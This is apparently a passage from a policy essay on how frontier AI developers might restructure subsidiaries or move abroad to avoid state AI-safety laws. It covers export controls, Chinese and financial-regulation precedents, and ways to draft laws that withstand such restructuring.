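- The administration's willingness to let Nvidia sell chips to China is some evidence that it would be more permissive than the argument assumes.
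- There are no good estimates of where every frontier company's computers are.
- A company that was already extremely far ahead of its competitors might survive the loss of its American assets.

A developer clearly needs American money. Venture capital investment in 2025 was $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe, according to figures one reader cited from Crunchbase, a company database. Anthropic's record US stock-market listing was worth $119.5 billion, according to The Business Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). But Americans can buy shares in foreign companies, so Alder would lose them as investors only if the US government forbade the investment or they lost confidence in the company.

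### Weights and know-how

Another reader objected that export rules didn't cover model weights. The Biden administration had issued a rule in January 2025 to control the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department claimed a broader power. It ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to the letter quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. That included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

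The department cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies and a regulation on military-intelligence uses. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls the department's position novel in treating a model as an item under export law and giving someone access to a model as an export. No court ruled on either claim, because the department withdrew the order on 30 June. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on release standards and report malicious activity.

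The legal theory is therefore untested, but the order worked within hours, which supports Redwood Research's practical point. A company incorporated abroad is a foreign person, so if Alder received a similar order, it would need a licence to send its weights to Alder Offshore, or even to let the subsidiary use the model.

The order would have less effect on structure A, because nobody exports the finished weights from the United States. The department could restrict the training code and technical advice that Alder sends to its subsidiary. It could also argue that the model is a foreign product of American technology, which export rules sometimes cover, but that argument would extend an already novel legal theory.

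IEEPA has an exception for "information or informational materials". A federal judge relied partly on it in *TikTok v. Trump* (2020) to block a ban on the video app. A developer could argue that model weights are information too, although the exception doesn't cover some material already under export control. Redwood Research also considers whether the recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs weakens the case for using IEEPA to block a transaction. It argues that blocking a transaction is different because it is an outright restriction, whereas tariffs are taxes.

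Neither power can do much about what researchers remember. Up to 70% of the technical staff at leading US laboratories were born abroad, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Some might welcome a foreign office, especially after an order that barred them from using their own company's models. Redwood Research doubts that remembered expertise would be enough to compete with the laboratories that stayed. That may be right for an independent start-up, but Alder Offshore would have its parent's money and could recruit for years.

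### Gradual moves and mere subsidiaries

Redwood Research thinks that moving employees and data centres a few at a time would also provoke a substantial backlash, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that a sudden departure would. The Biden administration's 2025 rule would have made some American companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States, but it is no longer in force. Readers pointed out that companies are already building data centres in the Middle East with American chips, and that Mistral, a French laboratory, hired heavily from Meta and Google DeepMind without any objection from the US government. The author replied that a mass exodus would be easier to act against than people leaving gradually.

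Moving a whole company means moving millions of chips, but Alder needs 50,000 for one training run and could rent them from an American cloud company's site abroad. The government might regard the rental as a success for American exports.

Registering a subsidiary gives the government even less reason to act, since it moves no chips or staff and large companies do it all the time. The outbound investment rules, which rest on IEEPA, show that the president can forbid Americans to set up certain AI companies in China. The case for blocking a subsidiary in Ireland or Singapore is weaker, because neither country is an adversary. The Redwood argument therefore shouldn't much reassure an official worried about structures A to D. It explains why Alder is likely to stay in the United States, and all four structures allow it to stay.

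### Federal powers and state laws

California and New York can't invoke export controls or IEEPA. They depend on the federal executive to do so, and the executive has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and has no obvious reason to stop a company from avoiding them.

The Anthropic episode suggests what prompts the federal government to act. According to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), the order followed a report that users could get around the safeguards on Fable's cyber abilities, and a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". The conditions Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed for lifting the order concerned security and cooperation with the federal government, and didn't include compliance with any state's law.

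If a frontier company tried to leave the country because of SB 53, the president might well block the move to keep the technology in the United States, which would incidentally benefit California. But he could also try to give the company what it wanted by pressing Congress to override SB 53. If the company only rearranged its subsidiaries, he would probably do nothing.

A federal frontier law would change this, because the government that made the rules would also have the powers to stop a company from leaving. Such a law is more likely than the executive's hostility to state laws suggests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the core elements of the state frontier bills are already inspiring a possible federal one.

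Federal export powers also do not apply to a move from California to Texas. Such a move would weaken California's claim that the company makes its decisions in the state, and it would be much easier than moving abroad. The developer would still be doing business in California if it kept its customers there.

### Manus and Beijing's response

China provides the clearest case of a government acting against an AI company that had moved abroad. Manus, which makes an AI agent for tasks such as market research and coding, began as the product of a Chinese start-up. In 2025 it moved its operations to Singapore, cut its Chinese team to core technical staff and stopped serving users in China, according to media reports cited in *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models,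 so it had far less hardware to move than a frontier developer does.

Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus, for about $2 billion according to Reuters. Founders and investors had hoped that moving to Singapore would keep companies clear of both Beijing and Washington, a strategy called "Singapore-washing", as Small (2026) explains in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*. But China investigated whether the deal broke its laws on export control and technology transfer. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that China also barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country.

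On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced that it was prohibiting Meta's US$2 billion purchase of Singapore-based Manus and told the parties to cancel the deal. Beijing feared that promising AI companies would leave and take their technology and talent to the United States, according to Lim's *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* (2026). At the beginning of June, Meta cut off Manus's staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus said on 1 September that it was operating independently again under its founders.

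So Singaporean registration did not protect the deal, which took about four months to block and another four to unwind. But the announced order only cancelled the sale. It did not require Manus to return to China, which the company had left before Beijing intervened. For Alder, the closest equivalent would be a president who ignored Alder Offshore for a year and then blocked its sale to a foreign buyer.

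### Moonshot and StepFun's return to Chinese registration

The Chinese government also put pressure on AI companies whose operations had stayed in China. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and StepFun operate in Beijing and Shanghai. Both had holding companies in the Cayman Islands, a common way to raise foreign money. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have similar structures.

In March 2026 China's securities regulator said it had told some companies with offshore structures to unwind them before listing their shares. StepFun was doing so by April, according to three people quoted in a Reuters report carried in The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*. A Chinese financial newspaper reported in May that StepFun had finished, according to The Standard's *Stepfun, China's AI Six Tigers, finishes new US$2.5b funding round*.

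The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reported that Moonshot was still undecided in April about dismantling its structure but had begun by July. Wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden* cites the Wall Street Journal's sources as saying that Moonshot was close to finishing in November. Moonshot buys back its investors' shares in the Cayman company, and the investors can then invest the money in the main Chinese company.

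Such a restructuring takes six to twelve months and could make it harder to raise foreign capital, according to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*, which summarizes reporting by The Information. This is a rough guide to how hard it is to move a parent company even when the staff and computers stay where they are. Moonshot's investors don't seem to have been put off, since its reported valuation rose from $18 billion to about $50 billion while it reorganized.

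Beijing could bring these companies home without an AI law because they wanted to list their shares and the regulator controls approval. Their Cayman parents hadn't exempted them from China's AI rules anyway, because any AI service for the Chinese public has to pass a security assessment, wherever its ultimate owner is registered.

Chinese regulators seem less concerned about foreign subsidiaries. Moonshot has had a company in Singapore since July 2023, and in October 2026 it was recruiting sales staff there, according to The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot AI to operate in Singapore, jobs post shows*. It was expanding the subsidiary while moving the parent back to China.

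### OpenAI's promise to California

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's plan to restructure its for-profit business. About $19 billion in funding depended on the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI said it had "no plans to leave" (quoted in Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat*, 2025).

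The following month OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), who agreed not to object to the restructuring. OpenAI promised to keep its nonprofit parent and its operating company headquartered in California. The promise is subject to the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission and to both boards' fiduciary duties (their legal duties to the organizations they run). A board that concluded in good faith that those duties required a move could argue that the promise allowed it.

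The nonprofit must also give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state. The notice must include all material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the nonprofit's expense. The memorandum gives him no express veto, but he could take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI can't end the agreement without his consent.

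The promise covers only OpenAI's headquarters, so the company could train every model in Texas or Norway without breaking it. The memorandum doesn't limit how many foreign subsidiaries OpenAI forms or require incorporation in California. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). For SB 53, the promise mainly helps keep the company's decisions, and the people who make them, within reach of California's courts.

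### Earlier threats to leave

OpenAI had raised the possibility of leaving before. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI stayed, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

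In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that leaving wouldn't help a company, because the bill would apply to anyone doing business in the state. Governor Newsom vetoed it the next month, objecting mainly that it focused on the largest and most expensive models.

Developers have been more willing to withdraw a product than to move their headquarters. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and restored the service about four weeks later with new privacy notices and controls. Elon Musk moved the headquarters of X and SpaceX from California to Texas after announcing the plan in July 2024, but the law he cited as a reason concerned schools and pupils' gender identity. No American frontier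 developer appears to have moved its headquarters abroad because of an AI law.

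## How a law can be drafted to withstand restructuring

A developer can easily rearrange its subsidiaries, even though moving abroad is hard, and legislators can draft a law to account for such restructuring. An early text of New York's RAISE Act had one rule for companies structured to escape liability and another for models that were transferred, but neither rule is in the law that takes effect in January.

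### The rules New York dropped

The early text, S6953-A from the New York State Legislature, told courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and impose joint and several liability on affiliated companies. The state could then have collected a whole penalty from any of them. A court had to do this if it found that:

- the companies, in setting up their structure, "took steps to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability"
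- the resulting structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or a court order.

Suppose Alder Offshore is the only developer and has no money to pay a penalty. To pierce the corporate veil under ordinary rules, the state would have to attack the separation between Alder and its subsidiary. Under S6953-A, it would have had to show why Alder built the structure. An email explaining that a foreign subsidiary would keep penalties away from the parent would have been strong evidence, even if the subsidiary held proper board meetings. Alder could still have answered that it created the subsidiary to hire foreign researchers, and a court would have had to decide whether Alder's purpose was to avoid liability and whether its steps were unreasonable.

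The clause dealt with who pays a penalty, so it did nothing about structures that kept every company outside the law, as structure B does if none of its companies is a developer. The text also didn't define "affiliated entities", so it would have been unclear whether the clause covered Birch.

Under the second rule, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself, the recipient became the responsible developer. Buying a finished model from Alder Offshore doesn't make Birch a frontier developer under the current Act. The deleted rule would have made Birch responsible, but if Alder Offshore had kept even a licence to use the model, it would have remained the developer.

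The two rules were removed at different times. S6953-B, the version that both houses passed on 12 June 2025, no longer had the liability clause but kept the transfer rule (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Governor Hochul signed S6953-B in December, before her agreed revisions were made (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). The March 2026 amendment replaced the whole article with one that has no transfer rule. *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* (Palfreyman, 2026) says the signed law lets regulators pierce the corporate veil when a company structures itself in bad faith, but S6953-B has no such provision.

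Another change in S6953-B favoured developers by preserving a large developer's right to argue that another person or entity was responsible for harm resulting from a violation. The current Act has a narrower version of this right, which covers harm from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. A parent can therefore still blame its subsidiary for an accident, and the clause that would have made both pay is gone.

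California's vetoed SB 1047 had the same two-part liability clause, almost word for word, and New York's drafters presumably copied it. The California Senate gave the bill final approval on 29 August 2024 (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

Nobody involved appears to have explained publicly why New York dropped either rule. Hochul's approval message objected to the bill in general, saying it imposed "broad compliance obligations" "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). According to City & State (2025), Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to California's SB 53, and the final deal used that law as its base. The transfer rule may therefore have disappeared simply because the California law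 had nothing like it.

Hochul wanted a "unified benchmark" with California, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025). The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment because it reduced "patchwork policy". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from technology companies, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. These accounts don't explain why the legislature had removed the liability clause six months earlier.

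### A law triggered by research spending

A law could also avoid some of these problems by covering companies based on their research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offer sample wording that would cover any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They treat the figure as illustrative and suggest that a legislature could count only spending on computers, or combine a spending test with a training threshold.

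The main objection to thresholds like 10^26 operations is that training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, performed better when given more computing power to reason with after training, and the smaller o1-mini beat many larger models at coding. Counting the operations is also getting harder. A developer may abandon a training run and restart it, or use one model to write training data for another, and a law has to specify which of those operations count. Companies can exploit any ambiguity to stay just below the threshold.

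A spending test makes it pointless to split one model's training between two companies to keep each below 10^26 operations. It also suits structure D, because the duties would cover everything a developer does, including work on models it never releases.

But a developer might instead create several companies and divide its research costs among them so that none exceeds the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection themselves and reply that courts and regulators already have four ways of dealing with such schemes. They also expect evasion to be obvious, because only five to ten American companies work at the frontier.

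Two of the four deal mainly with debts:

- **Veil piercing.** One of the cases they cite is *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), in which a man had allegedly divided his New York taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court refused to hold him personally liable just because he had split up the fleet. It did leave open a claim that the companies were really one business and should answer together.
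- **Substantive consolidation**, in which a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of several companies. In *In re Owens Corning* (2005), the case they cite, a federal appeals court refused to do it, because lenders had relied on the companies being separate.

These doctrines also vary by state, and legislatures can narrow them. Louisiana's courts used a list of factors to decide whether to disregard the separation between affiliated companies, and many of those factors were ordinary features of a corporate group. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 277 (SB 10)* (2024), a 2024 statute ended this practice and now requires grounds that would also justify disregarding the separation between a company and an individual.

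The other two are more useful here because they can determine whether a law applies. Labour law's integrated enterprise test treats several companies as one employer, depending on how far they share operations, management, control of labour relations and ownership. In *Radio & Television Broadcast Technicians v. Broadcast Service of Mobile* (1965), the US Supreme Court used it to treat a group of radio stations as one employer, so one of the stations met the federal labour board's revenue threshold. An AI regulator would need something close to this. The last of the four is banking law's common control test, which has a 25% threshold.

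### The reply applied to structures B and C

Suppose Alder spends $900 million a year on AI research and Alder Offshore spends $600 million. The sample wording, read literally, covers neither company because it doesn't mention affiliates. Under an integrated enterprise test, a regulator could add the two figures, because Alder owns all of Alder Offshore and, in structure B, the two work on the same model under one plan. A court might not need the test, since Alder supplied the money that Alder Offshore spent.

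The reply therefore works well against structure B, provided that someone notices how the work is divided. Outsiders would see one model with one brand, and the division might appear only in contracts and budgets, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's point about visibility is weaker here than they suggest.

In Structure C, everyone would know that Alder had spun out Birch, but it isn't clear what a regulator could do about it. The two companies have different managers and mostly different owners, so the integrated enterprise test probably fails. Veil piercing fails too, and consolidation would matter only in a bankruptcy. The remaining test is common control, which Alder's 30% stake meets if it carries votes and the legislature adopts the threshold used in banking law.

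If Birch is on its own, a $1 billion spending threshold may leave it with no duties. Renting the computers for Alder's planned run would cost about $170 million, so Birch could train that model and still spend far less than $1 billion in the year. Under SB 53, it would at least have the basic duties.

A spending test has one advantage in structure C. If Alder pays Birch to develop a model, the payment is arguably Alder's own research spending, so outsourcing the work wouldn't bring Alder below the threshold, as it might if only in-house costs counted. Alder would prefer to describe the payment as a licence fee for a finished model, which looks more like an ordinary purchase.

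Adding "together with its affiliates" to the sample wording could fix the easier cases. The state laws already use this phrase for revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem open to this change, since their conclusion mentions regulating "related entities acting in concert".

### How American banks took swaps outside US rules

Financial regulators faced a similar problem with swaps after the 2008 crisis. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. American International Group had nearly collapsed because of swaps sold largely through a London office, and Congress put the swaps market under federal rules in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) as the main regulator.

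Congress applied the commission's rules to foreign activities only if they had "a direct and significant connection" with US commerce or broke rules against evasion. The commission had to decide what that meant for an American bank's subsidiary in London.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's guidance of July 2013 gave great weight to whether the American parent had guaranteed the subsidiary's debts, because the parent could then have to cover losses in London. With a guarantee, many of the subsidiary's swaps with other foreign firms had to meet American requirements, such as sending trades through a clearing house or making them on a regulated platform, unless comparable foreign rules applied instead. Without one, the subsidiary's trades with other foreign firms could usually escape those requirements.

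Large American banks responded by removing the guarantees from their swap agreements, as the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2014. In August 2015 Reuters reported that hundreds of billions of dollars of trades by US banks had seemed to vanish from the American market. It named Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley.

A bank could do this by changing the terms on which a subsidiary dealt with its customers, without selling the subsidiary or dismissing a trader. The parent could still choose to rescue the subsidiary if it was failing. In December 2007 Citigroup had taken on $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles that it had no legal duty to rescue.

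The commission already had a rule, dating from 2012, against structuring companies abroad to "willfully evade" the swap rules. It doesn't appear to have charged any bank under that rule for removing guarantees. A bank could say it was following the guidance, which had explained exactly what difference a guarantee made.

Changing the definitions was slow, and only partly successful:

- In November 2013, staff advised that some American requirements applied when people in the United States arranged a foreign dealer's swap. The industry objected, staff repeatedly postponed the policy, and the commission abandoned it in 2020.
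- In May 2016 the commission adopted a new category, the "foreign consolidated subsidiary", for its rules on the collateral that parties must post. It covers a foreign swap dealer whose results appear in an American parent's consolidated accounts, with or without a guarantee. The rules apply only to dealers without a banking regulator that sets their collateral requirements.
- In October 2016 the commission proposed using the same category to decide who must register as a dealer. It never adopted the proposal.
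- In July 2020 it adopted a narrower category for registration, the "significant risk subsidiary". The parent must have more than $50 billion in assets and the subsidiary must be a large enough part of the group. But there is an exception for subsidiaries of bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision, which describes the five groups that Reuters named.

The regulator widened its definitions, but it took almost three years to make the first change and later retreated from the broadest one. This happened in an industry with a few large, well-known companies and heavy press attention. Evasion by frontier developers might be just as obvious and take just as long to stop.

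The accounting test could still be useful in an AI law. Alder would have to consolidate Alder Offshore in its accounts, and independent auditors would check that it did. A 30% stake would not normally require Alder to consolidate Birch, but American accounting rules would require it if Alder has the power to direct the activities that matter most to Birch's results and bears a significant share of its losses or gains. That rule might cover Birch if it depends on Alder's money, contracts and computers, and the rule sets no fixed percentage that Alder could stay just below.

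The comparison also shows why it is useful for a regulator to have the power to make rules, as New York's supervising office does. The CFTC could use that power to revise its definitions without a new statute.

### The export rule on companies 50% owned by listed parties

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Historically, the restrictions didn't apply to a listed company's subsidiaries unless those subsidiaries were also on the list.

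Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, describes how Chinese AI companies formed new subsidiaries after BIS listed them. About five weeks after its listing, Zhipu AI set up a wholly owned subsidiary with about $63 million in capital and some of Zhipu's leaders. The chip designer Biren also formed two new companies. Kharon shows that these subsidiaries could have sought restricted technology without facing their parents' restrictions, but not that any of them obtained it.

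In September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which would extend the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) describes the rule as a response to this kind of circumvention. Listed parties' stakes are added together, so the rule would cover a company owned 30% by one listed party and 20% by another. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that control through board seats or management rights is not enough without that level of ownership. The rule also excludes American companies.

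The Affiliates Rule is not in force as of December 2026, because BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025 and then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The suspension is part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS hasn't indicated whether it will change the rule before restoring it.

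If an AI law borrowed this test, it would cover Alder Offshore but not Birch. It would also cover Birch if Alder Offshore bought another 20%, because the combined stake would be exactly 50%. The outbound investment rules require more than 50%, so Birch would still have no parent under them. Small differences in wording like this matter because a group can choose the size of its stakes.

Adding up stakes makes sense for export controls, which aim to keep technology from every listed owner, but less so for deciding who directs a developer. Two technology companies that each own 25% of a laboratory may be rivals, and neither may be able to tell it what to train.

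The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wants to go further. Its *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely military ties, but that list restricts only defence procurement, and the Affiliates Rule doesn't cover it. The think tank compares this with how spyware makers have used subsidiaries. After export controls restricted Israel's QuaDream, for example, the company used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers.

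One of its proposals is to track the people behind restricted companies as well as the companies. In an AI law, this would draw attention to Birch if Alder's former executives ran it, but also to employees who had left Alder to start a real competitor. Tracking people is therefore better suited to deciding whom to investigate than who owes a duty.

### Choices for a drafter

The table sets out six provisions that a legislature could use, alone or together.

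| Provision | What it catches | Whom it may catch wrongly | Objection about reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count compute across the group | Structure B | An affiliate that only adapts the group's model for its own product | It counts work that a foreign company did in its own country |
| Define control, for example at 25% of votes | Structure C, if Alder keeps a voting stake of 30% | A start-up with a large but passive investor | An American shareholder's revenue can enlarge a foreign laboratory's duties |
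| Treat companies acting in concert as one | Structure B, and joint training by Alder and Birch | Suppliers, customers and research partners | A foreign partner may acquire duties through an American one |
| Pass duties to a successor | A sale of the finished model to Birch | A buyer in good faith, or a cloud company that only stores the weights | It may follow a model to a buyer with no tie to the state |
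| Apply the law to anyone whose model reaches the market | Structure A, and structure C if Alder sells the model | A developer whose customer resells without permission | Small, if the duties concern a model sold in the state |
| Require a local representative | An offshore developer that is hard to serve with papers | Small foreign developers and volunteers | It works as a barrier to trade, and foreign states may copy it |

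**Group-wide compute.** California could close the gap in structure B by adding one sentence that treats a person as having used any computing power its affiliate used to train the same model, including the model's earlier stages. Alder would then have to count Alder Offshore's pretraining as well as its own work. A start-up that fine-tunes a stranger's free model would count only the computing power it used itself, because the stranger isn't an affiliate. The *Barclays Bank* ruling on worldwide income makes the objection to counting foreign work fairly weak.

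A law could reduce duplicate paperwork for an affiliate that only adapts the group's model by accepting one framework and one report for the whole group. It should require the group to name the company responsible for both documents, and the other companies should remain liable if that company fails to act.

A strict ownership threshold can impose extra duties on a laboratory because of a passive investor. Suppose an oil company with $20 billion in revenue buys 26% of a laboratory that earns $40 million, takes no board seat and supplies nothing but money. If the law counts an owner's revenue as the laboratory's once its stake reaches 25%, the laboratory would become a large frontier developer, even though the oil company has no say in its models. The laboratory might turn down the investment to avoid the extra duties.

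A presumption would work better than a strict rule. The law could presume control at 25% and let the developer rebut the presumption by showing that the investor has no board seat, no veto over the business and no important contract with the developer. The oil company's laboratory could easily show this, but Birch would have trouble if Alder also held an exclusive licence and supplied Birch's computers. Federal securities law already draws a similar distinction by letting some investors with less than 20% of a listed company file a shorter disclosure if they don't seek to influence control.

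The law should also presume control below 25% when an investor can appoint most of the directors. Otherwise Alder could avoid the presumption by cutting its stake to 24% while still choosing most of the board.

A drafter who copies New York's phrase "acting in concert" should specify what the companies are acting together to do. "Acting in concert to train a frontier model" would cover Alder and Birch if each carried out one stage under a shared plan. It wouldn't cover a chip supplier or a customer that licenses the finished model. A university that contributes a small experiment may still need an exemption.

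New York's deleted transfer rule made the recipient "the large developer", which suggests that the seller stopped being one. A group could have transferred all its rights to a company with no money and left that company with the duties. A stronger version would give the recipient duties for the future and keep the seller liable for its past conduct. It could also keep the seller responsible until the recipient had filed its own disclosure statement. The rule should cover a buyer that takes control of the weights, even if the seller keeps a licence, but not a cloud company that only stores them for someone else.

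A provision that applies to models sold in the state is the easiest to defend against the objection about foreign reach, because the developer or its customers chose to sell there. It is also the hardest to avoid by changing a contract. But it doesn't cover structure D. To cover internal models, a state needs another connection, such as directing the training from an office in the state. That would cover Alder's executives in San Francisco. The law could require that the main decisions about the training run be made in the state, so that it doesn't cover a foreign laboratory just because one director lives there.

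A representative like the EU's doesn't pay the provider's fines, so an American state could instead make the developer itself easier to sue. New York's legislature could require developers to use their disclosure statements to appoint an agent to receive lawsuits and to consent to the jurisdiction of the state's courts.

In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania treat a company's registration as consent to lawsuits there on any subject. One of the five justices in the majority suspected that such a law might burden interstate commerce too much. Consent limited to cases under the frontier law should be easier to defend. That consent would still depend on the developer filing, so it can't replace a rule based on the market.

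### Purpose clauses

A legislature can't foresee every corporate structure, so it may also want an anti-avoidance clause, which applies the law to arrangements companies make to escape it. S6953-A had one for liability only. A broader clause could also apply to coverage, for example by treating Alder as a frontier developer if it arranged for another company to train a model in order to avoid the duties.

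A "purposely and unreasonably" standard would have let Alder defend almost any structure that also had a business reason. Many tax treaties now use a lower standard, under which a company can lose a benefit if obtaining it was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement. Under that wording, Alder's wish to hire foreign researchers wouldn't protect it if escaping the law was another main reason for the structure.

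The lower standard would make it harder for honest companies to know in advance whether a new foreign office might create duties under the law. In New York, the supervising office could reduce that uncertainty by publishing examples or by answering a company's questions before it restructures. A company that formed a subsidiary years before anyone proposed the law would have a good defence if the subsidiary's work hadn't changed since.

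Opposition to the details is also likely. A coalition wrote that the original RAISE bill would "impose unworkable burdens" on developers, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. A legislature that has to bargain could reasonably prioritize the definitions, since officials can apply them without proving why a company acted. The swap rules had a purpose clause from 2012, but the banks' London subsidiaries came back under the collateral rules only when the commission looked at the parent's accounts instead of at guarantees.
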